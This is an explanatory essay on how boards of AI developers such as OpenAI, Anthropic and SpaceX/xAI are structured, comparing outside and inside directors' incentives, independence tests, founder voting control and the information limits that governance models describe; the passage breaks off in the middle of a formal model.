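# Outside directors on the boards of AI companies, and their tension with insiders

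## What does a board do, and who counts as an outside director?

A board of directors is the group that holds final legal authority over a company or nonprofit organisation. Directors who also work there, usually as senior executives, are called insiders, or inside directors. A director who does not work there is an outside director, even if he or she has other ties to the organisation. Outsiders fill most board seats at nearly all large American companies, and shareholders rely on them to check the managers.

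A few AI developers have also given their boards the job of upholding an official mission against commercial pressure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have each written a purpose into their founding documents, broadly that advanced AI should benefit humanity, and have told the public that their boards will uphold it. How much outside directors can help keep that promise depends on what powers a board has and how independent they are of the company in practice.

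### What a board decides

OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business under the direction of its board. Shareholders elect the directors but have no right to run the business, according to the legal textbook Open Casebook. Each director ordinarily has one vote, and a majority of those present at a valid meeting decides. A board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so a majority that wants to overrule a colleague has to hold a meeting.

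The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, sets long-term strategy, and approves major transactions, though some of these, such as most mergers, also need the shareholders' consent. It can delegate nearly all of its powers to committees of its own members. However, a committee cannot change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or give the board's approval to matters that legally require a shareholder vote.

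Managers do almost everything else. Company statutes once read as if directors ran the business day by day, which nobody expected of a large corporation's board. In 1974, a committee of the American Bar Association therefore added "under the direction of" to the model statute that many states draw on, according to an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. At an AI developer, managers plan the training of new models, run the safety tests and prepare the launches. Delaware's statute does not require a board to vote on releasing a model, so directors who want to make that decision have to reserve it for themselves.

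Scholars usually divide a board's work into monitoring (checking management) and advising (helping management make good decisions). Directors depend on managers' reports for both. Section 141 allows for this by protecting a director who relies in good faith on what the company's officers present.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe two main duties, care and loyalty. What these duties require depends on the kind of organisation, for example when a board is deciding whether to delay a profitable AI model for six months of further safety tests.

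In an ordinary company, care means that directors inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty means that they put the corporation and its shareholders ahead of their own interests. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide to its company law, adds that directors should read managers' information critically and "not accept it blindly". But courts generally find a breach of care only where directors were grossly negligent. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a careful, good-faith decision by a board whose majority had no conflicting interest, even if the decision turns out badly. So the board may delay the model, as long as it acts for the good of the company and its shareholders. For instance, it might decide that a serious accident would cost them more than six months of sales.

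A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company both take this form. Their directors may delay the model for the public's sake even if shareholders lose by it, but they are under little legal pressure to do so. Delaware law does not rank the three interests, so a board that released the model at once could also defend its decision, if it was informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgment. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, a stake worth $2 million if that is less.

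A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose, and they may not pay out its surplus to the people who control it. The six months of lost revenue matter to them only to the extent that the money would have served that purpose. The state's attorney general, rather than an investor, enforces this duty. OpenAI combines two of these forms, since a charity appoints the directors of its public benefit corporation.

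### Insider, outside, independent, disinterested

"Outside" is the loosest term for a director's position, because it means only that the director does not work for the company. An independent director must also meet a stated test of having no material tie to the company or its managers. The stock exchanges set the best-known tests.

Under the rules of Nasdaq, the American exchange that lists many technology companies, an independent director cannot be an executive or employee, and cannot have any relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. The company's own board decides whether such a relationship exists. Some ties disqualify a director automatically:

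- a job at the company within the past three years, or a close relative who has been one of its executives in that time;
- more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, leaving aside fees for serving on the board;
- a position as partner, executive or controlling shareholder of a business that trades with the company, if the yearly payments exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater.

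Owning shares, even a great many, does not by itself disqualify anyone. For that reason a further term is necessary. A financially disinterested director has no equity or other stake whose value depends on the company's commercial success. (Delaware's statute uses "disinterested" more narrowly, for a director with no material interest in one particular transaction and no material relationship with anybody who has one.)

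Four invented directors of an AI developer show how far the terms come apart.

| Director | Insider or outsider | Independent under Nasdaq's test | Financially disinterested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a tenth of the firm that sells the developer its chips | Outsider | Possibly | No |
| Old friend of the chief executive, who picked her for the board | Outsider | Probably | Yes |
| Staff engineer with a salary and no equity | Insider | No | Nearly |
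| Retired judge whom the developer pays in its own shares | Outsider | Probably | No |

The chip investor has no job at the developer, and a tenth of the supplier's shares would rarely give her control of it, so the automatic bar on trading partners may not apply to her. Yet she loses money if the developer slows down and buys fewer chips. The friend has no money at stake, and friendship is not on Nasdaq's list, but a careful board might still decide that the friendship would cloud her judgment. Delaware law is no stricter about how she got her seat, because nomination by an interested person is not by itself evidence against a director. She may still find it hard to vote to dismiss the man who chose her.

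The engineer owns no shares, and in that respect is freer than the judge. But her salary depends on the company's survival, and her job depends on an executive she is supposed to oversee. Many shareholders would welcome the way the judge is paid, because it aligns his interests with theirs. But on a board with a mission that may cost shareholders money, it also gives him a reason to favour the commercial side.

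Real boards contain similar mixtures. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, became an AI developer in February 2026 when it acquired xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, listed eight directors and classified five as independent. Four of the five run venture capital firms. The board considered the shares that these directors and their funds owned, and still found them independent.

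The fifth, Donald Harrison, was a senior executive at Google. He joined the board in 2015 as part of Google's investment in SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections*, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is still the second-largest shareholder after Musk. Google's Gemini also competes with Grok. SpaceX noted that its dealings with Google stayed within the 5% limit, but that limit is very loose for a company of Google's size, since 5% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion is some $17 billion a year. Harrison resigned in November 2026, while a group of independent directors was considering a merger with Tesla, Musk's carmaker. SpaceX said he had no disagreement with the company.

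Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director since 2010, does not work there either, but the board left him off its list of independent directors. He runs the investment firm Valor, and Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had pledged part of the money from its share sale to repay debt that Valor and others held.

A court can also disagree with the result of an exchange's test. Tesla classes most of its directors as independent under Nasdaq's standards. A judge nevertheless struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package in 2024, ruling that the board had lacked independence when it awarded the pay in 2018 (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*). A later ruling restored the package. Delaware has since given the exchanges' tests more weight. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's test, courts now presume that the director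 is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.

### When a founder holds the votes

Nasdaq ordinarily requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company doesn't need an independent majority or fully independent committees for nominations and executive pay, though its audit committee must still consist of independent directors. SpaceX uses the exemption and planned to seat Gracias on the committee that reviews executives' pay and recommends new directors.

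A 2024 study by the National Association of Corporate Directors, cited by Dastin and colleagues, found that insiders held most board seats at only 3% to 4% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. Meta, another large AI developer, qualifies for the exemption but has kept a mostly independent board.

Even so, Meta's independent directors cannot prevail over its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for long. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, describes the company's two classes of shares: one carries a single vote and the other carries ten. If a founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, every one of them with ten votes, and everybody else holds the ordinary kind, the founder's portion of the votes is

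10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*).

On these assumptions, a holder with 14% of the shares has about 62% of the votes, and a holder with more than one eleventh of the shares (roughly 9%) has a majority. Zuckerberg actually has 14% of the economic interest and more than 61% of the votes, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the PRI website.

Zuckerberg has one vote on the board, like any other director, so the outside directors could outvote him. But shareholders elect the directors, and under Delaware's usual rule, whoever holds most of the shareholder votes can remove any director without giving a reason. A board that defied a controlling founder could expect its decision to last only until the founder replaced enough of its members.

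SpaceX, now a Texas corporation, protects its founder further. Fortune reported that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale. Holders of the ten-vote shares, most of which are his, can also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that boards of founder-controlled companies typically keep at least the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but at SpaceX only the holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk. Pension fund officials complained in a letter, which Fortune (2026) reported in May, that he could lose his job only by voting against himself.

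In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter on behalf of pension funds and other large shareholders, the Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX for one vote per share and a substantially independent board. The Council conceded that founder-led companies can create a great deal of value, but it was concerned about accountability to investors. The exchanges' independence rules likewise exist mainly to protect shareholders from managers. A board could satisfy all of them and still release a dangerous product because it was profitable. For a company with a public mission, who chooses the directors matters at least as much as whether they meet these rules. OpenAI has given much of that choice to a nonprofit, and Anthropic has given much of it to a trust.

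No method of appointing directors gives them knowledge of the company. In its filing, SpaceX credited Gwynne Shotwell, its president and an inside director, with "in-house knowledge" of its operations, technology and research. It recommended most of its outside directors for their experience in investment and business. Some of them must know SpaceX well, because Luke Nosek has served since 2008 and Randy Glein attended board meetings as a non-voting observer for well over a decade before he became a director. But both came to know it as investors. People usually learn how a company works by taking a job there, investing in it, doing business with it or spending years beside its managers, and each of these gives them a reason to be lenient with it. A director with no such ties is freer to judge the company but often knows less about it, and has to rely far more on what the managers choose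 to report.

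## Why might outside directors give the mission more weight than insiders do?

Directors who work at an AI developer can lose a lot if the board puts the mission ahead of revenue. That decision may lower the value of their shares, put their jobs at risk, anger their colleagues and let a competitor get ahead. Outside directors usually have less to lose in each of these ways. They may also have a reputation elsewhere to protect, and the company may have chosen them because they care about its mission. None of these reasons applies to every outside director.

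### Separating proposals from approval

Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) made a classic economic case for having different people propose and approve decisions. It divided a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and checking the results and setting rewards (monitoring). Managers are well placed to propose decisions and carry them out because they have detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. But managers who do not bear most of the financial consequences may choose what suits them. Fama and Jensen argued that organisations with this problem survive by giving approval and monitoring to other people, with a board at the top.

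"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) predicts that insiders will have the most influence on company boards because they know the business. It predicts that outsiders will settle disputes between executives and handle the matters on which managers' interests conflict most with shareholders', such as executive pay and the search for a new chief executive. If such a board fails, a buyer can acquire the company's shares and replace its managers.

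Nobody can take over a charity in this way. Fama and Jensen therefore thought that a charity board of insiders and their chosen outsiders would give donors little protection. They observed that charities generally have few or no employees as voting directors. Most directors are large donors who serve without pay, and their gifts reassure other donors that the directors take the job seriously.

OpenAI, which began as a charity, followed this pattern only in part. When it set up a commercial arm in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) listed eight directors, three of them employees: Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. One of the five outsiders, Holden Karnofsky, resembled the typical donor-director. He joined the board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he founded, gave OpenAI $30 million, according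 to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*.

The theory does not fit AI developers perfectly, because it deals with managers who misuse money that shareholders or donors entrusted to them. If a company releases a dangerous model too early, its managers and shareholders may both profit while the public bears the harm. A separate vote by outsiders helps the public only if they care about the public, or at least have less reason than the managers to ignore it.

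### The money at stake

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, was a director until November 2023. In May 2026, he testified that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The testimony came in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, who accused him and Altman of abandoning its founding mission. Musk's lawyer also questioned him about a line from his 2017 journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk runs a rival developer, and the journal line does not show how Brockman voted as a director. But whatever his motives, a decision that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would now cost him about $300 million.

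Anthropic's seven co-founders have stakes on the same scale, each worth about $20 billion at the $83 share price of the company's stock market listing in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. Two of them are inside directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, who also chairs the board. Anthropic's outside directors own far fewer shares. The table uses the listing price to value the holdings that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* took from the company's prospectus, and adds Brockman for comparison.

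| Person | Position | Value of stake | Loss if the company's value falls 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president, inside director until 2023 | About $30 billion | About $300 million |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive, inside director | $19.7 billion | $197 million |
| Vas Narasimhan | Outside director of Anthropic, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | $14.6 million | $146,000 |
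| Reed Hastings | Outside director of Anthropic, co-founder of Netflix | $780,000 | $7,800 |

Amodei's stake in Anthropic is about 25,000 times as large as that of Hastings, who was already a billionaire. But outsiders can have a larger financial interest than their personal holdings suggest. Yasmin Razavi, another outside director, owns no Anthropic shares in her own name, but she is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own some. A charitable fund that Hastings established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares at the listing. So the argument that outsiders give the mission more weight because they have less money at stake applies only to the extent that they are financially disinterested.

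OpenAI's insiders recognised early that directors' financial stakes could conflict with the mission. Brockman and Sutskever wrote the 2019 announcement, which set two limits on the charity's board. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the new commercial partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts to investors and employees.

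Suppose that three of the eight directors had stakes and favoured a large payout. Under ordinary majority voting, they would need to persuade two of the other five. Under OpenAI's rule, their votes would not count, so the payout would need the support of three of those five.

The rule's effect depended heavily on what counted as a conflict. A payout clearly did, and the release date of a profitable model or almost any other large decision might, but the announcement did not say who would decide. The rule also covered only stakes in OpenAI itself, so it did not stop a director with a rival business from voting. It would not have restrained Altman either, if he had no equity. He has said publicly that he holds no ownership stake in OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026).

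OpenAI replaced the partnership with a public benefit corporation in October 2025. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explained that the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of that company. At the $852 billion valuation that the Associated Press gave in May 2026, that stake was worth about $220 billion. So even a Foundation director who owns no shares oversees a charity that can do much more if the business prospers. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

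Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder with $20 billion who did so would keep $4 billion, and a 1% fall in the company's value would then cost him or her personally $40 million instead of $200 million. The pledge is good evidence that the founders do not mainly want personal luxury, but it does not make them indifferent to Anthropic's commercial success. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's IPO Could Create 7 New Billionaires. Who Are They*. Even a founder who is certain to honour the pledge has a reason to want a high share price, because it means more money for the causes he or she supports.

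### Jobs, colleagues and competitors

Executives who sit on the board have to oversee their own boss. The chief executive can usually cut their budgets, give their projects to somebody else or fire them. Fama and Jensen expected companies to protect these executives by requiring the board's consent to dismiss them. Outside directors earn a living elsewhere and do not need this protection.

This argument is weaker for founders. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in pay in 2025, largely in stock and options, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That is less than a thousandth of the value of his shares, so neither he nor his co-founders need the pay. They might still care a great deal about keeping their positions, and Altman might too, even without equity. Outside directors can also feel they owe their seats to the chief executive, which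 is why researchers have studied directors appointed under a sitting chief executive.

Loyalty to colleagues may matter more to founders than salary, since few people find it easy to vote against a friend with whom they built a company. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since, and some of them met more than a decade ago. At OpenAI, Brockman disclosed financial ties to Altman during the trial, and Musk's side argued that financial incentives had led Brockman to support Altman, according to The American Bazaar. This is a litigant's claim, but it is plausible even if Brockman acted in good faith.

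The staff can put pressure on managers too. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, built a model of how this changes charities. He assumed that the managers choose how much the organisation produces, *N*, and what kind of work it does, *X*, where 0 is what the donors want and 1 is what the staff want. They try to make the following as large as possible:

*f*(*N*) − *g*|*X* − *X*ₘ| − *C*(1 − *X*).

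The first term is the managers' satisfaction from producing more. The second is their discomfort when the work differs from their own preference, *X*ₘ. The third is the trouble staff can cause, for instance by obstructing managers or embarrassing them in the press, which grows as *X* moves away from what the staff want. If *X* moves away from what the donors want, donations fall and the organisation can produce less.

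In the model, each additional unit of output matters less to the managers than the one before, so losing a $1 million donation is serious for a charity that spends $10 million a year but trivial for one that spends $1 billion. The staff, however, can make the managers' lives equally unpleasant at either charity. As a charity grows richer, its managers therefore attend less to donors and more to the staff, especially senior staff who see the chief executive often.

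Glaeser found this pattern in the history of American universities and hospitals. In 1890, universities freely dismissed professors who disagreed with the trustees, even on religious matters unrelated to their teaching. A century later, professors and senior administrators largely controlled the universities. Hospitals that had begun as charities for the poor became research centres that served leading doctors' interests. The boards also changed, because chief executives usually have a large say in choosing new directors.

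The model treats the board and the chief executive as a single manager, so it cannot show that outside directors would resist the staff, but it does suggest why they might. Staff have the most influence on people they see every day, and outside directors do not work beside them. But staff can still threaten to leave or criticise directors in public. In the Harvard Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* describes an "irreplaceable labor force" that helped to bring Altman back after the board dismissed him in 2023, and cites it as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted from its original commitments.

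The staff of an AI developer may also want different things from the professors and doctors in Glaeser's examples. Charity staff tend to seek influence over the work because a charity cannot give them its profits. AI staff often own shares, which gives them a strong reason to favour growth. The typical Anthropic employee could be worth more than $40 million after the listing, according to estimates that CBS News cited. Some staff still resist putting growth first. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, left in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported. Glaeser thought that staff influence had done charities only modest damage, partly because many employees shared their organisation's goals and partly because charities had to compete for donors and customers.

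Competition may harm an AI developer's mission more than it helps. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. In such a merger, insiders could lose their positions, much of their wealth and the chance to be first, while an outside director might lose only a part-time seat. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interpreted Anthropic's central business plan as using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and noted the company's warning that it would lose to rivals if the plan failed. People who work with that prospect in mind every day may come to see falling behind as the worst possible outcome. Outside directors who spend most of the month on other work are less likely to do so, though they may also underestimate how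 dangerous a careless rival would be.

### A reputation elsewhere

Fama and Jensen described another motive for outsiders to do the job properly. Most outside directors of large companies had important positions at other organisations, and their future earnings depended mainly on how well others thought they did those jobs. A board seat let them show that they were good at overseeing decisions. If the company's controls broke down badly, the loss to their reputations could easily exceed their modest fees as directors.

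But the effect of reputation on the mission depends on whose opinion the director cares about. Fama and Jensen had in mind other companies that might want to hire the director, and those companies mostly value people who protect shareholders. A director who blocked a profitable AI model might impress safety researchers but alarm future employers. An academic who studies AI risk could damage their reputation much more by approving a model that later caused an accident than by blocking a profitable one.

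Fear of blame can push a director towards either delaying a model or releasing it. After an accident, the public can find out who approved the model. If the board delays a model and nothing goes wrong, the lost sales are obvious, but it is hard to prove that the delay prevented any harm. Directors can also be criticised quickly. The day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Loeber wrote that if the decision proved unwise, it would cast serious doubt on the ability of the directors' other organisations to govern anything, let alone AI.

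### Choosing people who care

A company can also choose directors because they already care about its mission. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, partly for this purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the five trustees as financially disinterested and their power over the board as a way to align the company's governance with its mission. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* said in December 2023 that directors who owe their seats to the trust "won't easily forget those who nominated them and why they did it".

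Whether outside directors give the mission more weight depends on the people who choose them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that picking five trustees for this task was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

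The trust's membership has also changed. In 2023, at least two trustees had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and is strongly interested in the dangers of AI. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. In thezvi's view, the trust now looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

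Outsiders with the right convictions can also have competing interests. OpenAI's early boards contained several examples, which Loeber collected:

- Karnofsky left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic.
- Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left in January 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investments.
- Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board while developing Poe, a chatbot platform that used OpenAI's models and partly competed with them.
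- Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

Loeber argued that Toner and McCauley's shared affiliation made their votes predictable and cast doubt on their independence, but he did not accuse any of the directors of acting on a conflict of interest. A reader of his essay objected to his description of the research organisation as "highly ideological".

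D'Angelo's position was more clearly a problem than Toner's and McCauley's, because his own company could gain or lose from OpenAI's decisions. Boards that want directors who care about AI safety often find them in the same few organisations. For example, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, was one of Anthropic's trustees in 2023 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Directors with a common background may support one another against commercial pressure, but they are also less likely to notice mistakes they share.

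### The case for insiders as stewards

Selection can favour commitment to the mission just as well among insiders. Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter while he worked there, according to TIME. Daniela Amodei has said that she and her brother left OpenAI to build an organisation that put safety and responsibility first. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They will cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through an entity called Founder LLC.

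Anthropic can point to two decisions that probably cost it revenue. The Straits Times reported that it restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually capable in cybersecurity. It also declined to develop image and video generators, saying that it preferred to spend its computing power on research and safety. But a company might also hold back a dangerous hacking tool for fear of lawsuits, or stay out of the image market to concentrate on more profitable products. The decisions show that the founders will give up some sales, but not what they would do if the mission threatened Anthropic's survival or its place among the leading developers.

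OpenAI's history gives some support to both sides. Its insiders wrote rules that limited their own financial power, and Sutskever, an insider with equity, voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. But New York University professor Vasant Dhar said in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) that executives as well as investors had wanted to exploit the commercial opportunity once the technology succeeded. People who join a company for its mission can change their priorities as the stakes grow. Or they may still care about the mission but come to believe that whatever is good for the company is good for humanity. Cornell University professor Sarah Kreps warned about this in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, saying that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not even ask the right questions about public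 benefit.

Anthropic does not rely on its founders alone. The same filing that praises the founders also says that the company designed the trust to minimise the trustees' exposure to its financial performance, so that the trustees would be independent enough to check whether it was balancing profit and public benefit properly. This suggests that Anthropic does not think commitment to the mission makes financial incentives harmless.

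### Caring about the mission and judging what serves it

A director can care deeply about an AI developer's mission and still easily make decisions that harm it, because these missions are so broad. OpenAI's charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes a passage of the charter in which OpenAI says it will try to build such systems itself, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve the same result. A director could cite that charter in favour of racing ahead, slowing down, merging with a competitor or even closing the company.

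Suppose a board is deciding whether to delay a model for six months of further tests. The delay would reduce the chance of a disaster from the company's own model by two percentage points. It would also let a less careful competitor take the lead, which would raise the chance of an equally bad disaster by one point. On these invented figures, the delay serves the mission.

An inside director with a large stake might estimate both figures correctly but refuse to give up so much revenue to reduce the net risk by one point. An outside director with no stake might give up the revenue for any net reduction in risk, but mistakenly believe that the competitor adds three points of risk instead of one. Both would vote to release the model. Taking away the insider's shares might change his or her vote, but the outsider has none and needs better information. To estimate the risks, an outsider has to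 understand the test results and what competitors are likely to do.

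## How does the insiders' knowledge limit what outside directors can decide?

Outside directors can overrule an AI developer's managers, but most of what they know about its models comes from those managers. An executive who wants to launch a model can influence which risks the board discusses, how serious they look and how much time remains to deal with them. The outside directors can trust the executive, refuse to approve what they cannot check, or pay for an independent review. Their best choice depends on how much more the insiders know and how far the insiders' interests differ from the company's mission.

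### What reaches the board

Suppose that three weeks before a launch, a testing team finds that a new model sometimes gives useful help with a dangerous task. The team's manager decides whether the finding is worth reporting. A safety executive decides how to describe it in the risk assessment. The chief executive decides whether it goes on the board's agenda or on page 180 of the background documents. Nobody has to lie for the directors to miss it, because each summary leaves something out. A director who has never heard of the finding cannot ask about it. (OpenAI's directors cited a lack of candour when they dismissed Altman in 2023.)

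The law professors Nili and Kastiel argued in *Captured Boards* (2017) that directors who pass every test of independence still depend on management in practice, because they lack the time, resources and specific knowledge to obtain and analyse complex information themselves. They called this "informational capture", according to LexBlog's *How independent are independent directors* (2017). Stricter rules about directors' financial ties do not fix this problem.

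AI developers' safety policies differ in how much they help boards oversee risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether a board committee oversees risk. OpenAI got 90%, because its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from company leaders, and the board can reverse decisions. Anthropic got 25%. Its board approves changes to the safety policy and receives reports on what its models can do and how well its safeguards work, but it had no committee dedicated to risk. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less, and at most of the developers the chief executive had substantial discretion over whether to proceed with a model.

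The right to demand reports is valuable, but directors have to know what to ask for, and the people who write the reports usually work for the chief executive. Ordinary companies have a similar problem. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, from the Stanford Closer Look Series, describes a mismatch between what drives a company's performance and the figures its board receives, and attributes it to poor information flow from managers.

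### Great power and a few hours a year

Even a chief executive who hid nothing could not tell part-time directors everything. The board of a large American company typically meets eight times a year, according to *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026). If each meeting lasted five hours, the directors would meet for 40 hours a year, about one working week. In that time they would have to cover the accounts, executives' pay, the choice of a future chief executive, cybersecurity and much else, as well as the safety of any new AI models.

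Shapira and colleagues used company filings, surveys and interviews with directors to study two effects of this workload. Individual directors may receive hundreds of pages before a meeting. When they cannot absorb them all, they rely more on mental shortcuts and put less effort into learning about unfamiliar subjects. The board also runs out of time for discussion, which the researchers considered the tighter limit. If so, appointing an AI safety expert would help the board less than one might expect, because the expert would still need the other directors' attention to persuade them.

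Boards are reluctant to drop subjects that the law requires them to cover, so they tend to neglect others, such as long-term strategy or product safety. This could be a particular problem for a developer with an official mission. Securities law makes a listed company's directors spend time on its financial reports, while a public benefit corporation's directors are under little legal pressure to put the public first.

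Karnofsky described a more extreme version of the problem in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*. He wrote the essay in 2022, the year after he left OpenAI's board, while serving on the boards of Open Philanthropy and four other organisations. He thought work goes best when one person has the power to do it, enough time for it, clear responsibility for the result, and something to lose if it goes badly. A chief executive usually has all four. A nonprofit's directors have complete power over it, but they typically spend only a few hours a year on the job. It is often unclear what each of them is responsible for, and only their fellow directors can remove them.

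In Karnofsky's experience, outside directors often know almost nothing about the organisation they control. Staff, especially the chief executive, set much of the agenda. Boards tend either to approve whatever the chief executive suggests or to interfere heavily in whichever subjects the chief executive happens to raise, and both mistakes let the chief executive choose what the board thinks about.

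Karnofsky's solution was for directors to concentrate on a few duties and otherwise stay out of the way. The most important is to judge the chief executive. A good director, he wrote, will get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, that would serve the mission. But this is the subject on which the chief executive is the least reliable source. Other employees know far more than the directors do, yet they often find directors unapproachable and tell them little. Even when a director interviews the chief executive's direct reports and promises them anonymity, they often hesitate to speak freely.

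*Nonprofit Boards are Weird* is one person's account, without named examples, and Karnofsky guessed that only about half of it applied to for-profit boards. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the board is not the only check on a charity's chief executive, since large funders often investigate small organisations thoroughly. Investors can investigate an AI developer too, but they mostly want to know whether it will make money. The developer's outside directors may be the only people with both the authority to dismiss the chief executive and a duty to consider the mission, so it matters more if they are poorly informed.

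### Why a strict board may hear less

Executives may have good reasons to withhold information from directors, so more time would not solve everything. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) presents a formal model of a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. In the model, the chief executive knows things that the directors do not, and chooses how much to tell them. Better-informed directors give better advice, which the chief executive wants, but they also monitor more intensively, which he or she does not. Independent directors are tougher monitors, so the chief executive risks more by sharing information with them.

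A simplified version of the choice needs only three quantities. Let *g* be what the directors' advice is worth to the chief executive, let *L* be what the chief executive loses if the board overrules a plan, and let *d* be how much disclosure raises the chance of that happening. The chief executive will disclose the information if

*g* > *d* × *L*.

Suppose the chief executive values the board's advice at 3 and keeping the plan at 20. If disclosure to a friendly board raises the chance of losing the plan by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 2, which is less than the advice is worth. If disclosure to a strict board raises the chance by 40 points, the expected loss is 8, and the chief executive keeps quiet. The strict board would have made better use of the information, but it never gets it. Adams and Ferreira concluded that a board friendly to management can therefore be the best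 one for a company.

A board can be too friendly. Directors who would never overrule the chief executive might hear everything and still let a dangerous model go ahead. The argument for a friendly board also depends on the chief executive wanting the directors' advice. At an AI developer, the chief executive can ask some of the world's best researchers about technical matters, so a part-time director's advice on them may be worth very little. A former diplomat or central banker might have more to offer on dealings with governments. A friendly board would then get better information about politics than about the safety of the next model.

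A board could try to get around the problem by promising not to hold bad news against the executive who reports it. That promise is hard to keep if the executive reports one failed safety test after another. Adams and Ferreira also considered dividing the work between two boards, one to advise and one to monitor. A chief executive might speak more freely to the advisers, but only if they did not pass everything on to the monitors.

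### When insiders should make the decision

If outsiders know too little to decide well, they can leave the decision to insiders. Harris and Raviv (2008) concluded in *A Theory of Board Control and Size* that this is better for shareholders when the insiders' knowledge is important enough to outweigh their bias.

Harris and Raviv (2005), in an earlier draft of the article, gave the mathematics in full. The board has to choose the scale of a project, *s*, which at an AI developer could be how widely to release a new model. The best scale is *a* + *p*. Insiders learn *a* in the course of their work. Outsiders can learn *p*, which may concern the world outside the company, but only with effort. Choosing any other scale reduces profit by the square of the error:

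loss = (*s* − *a* − *p*)².

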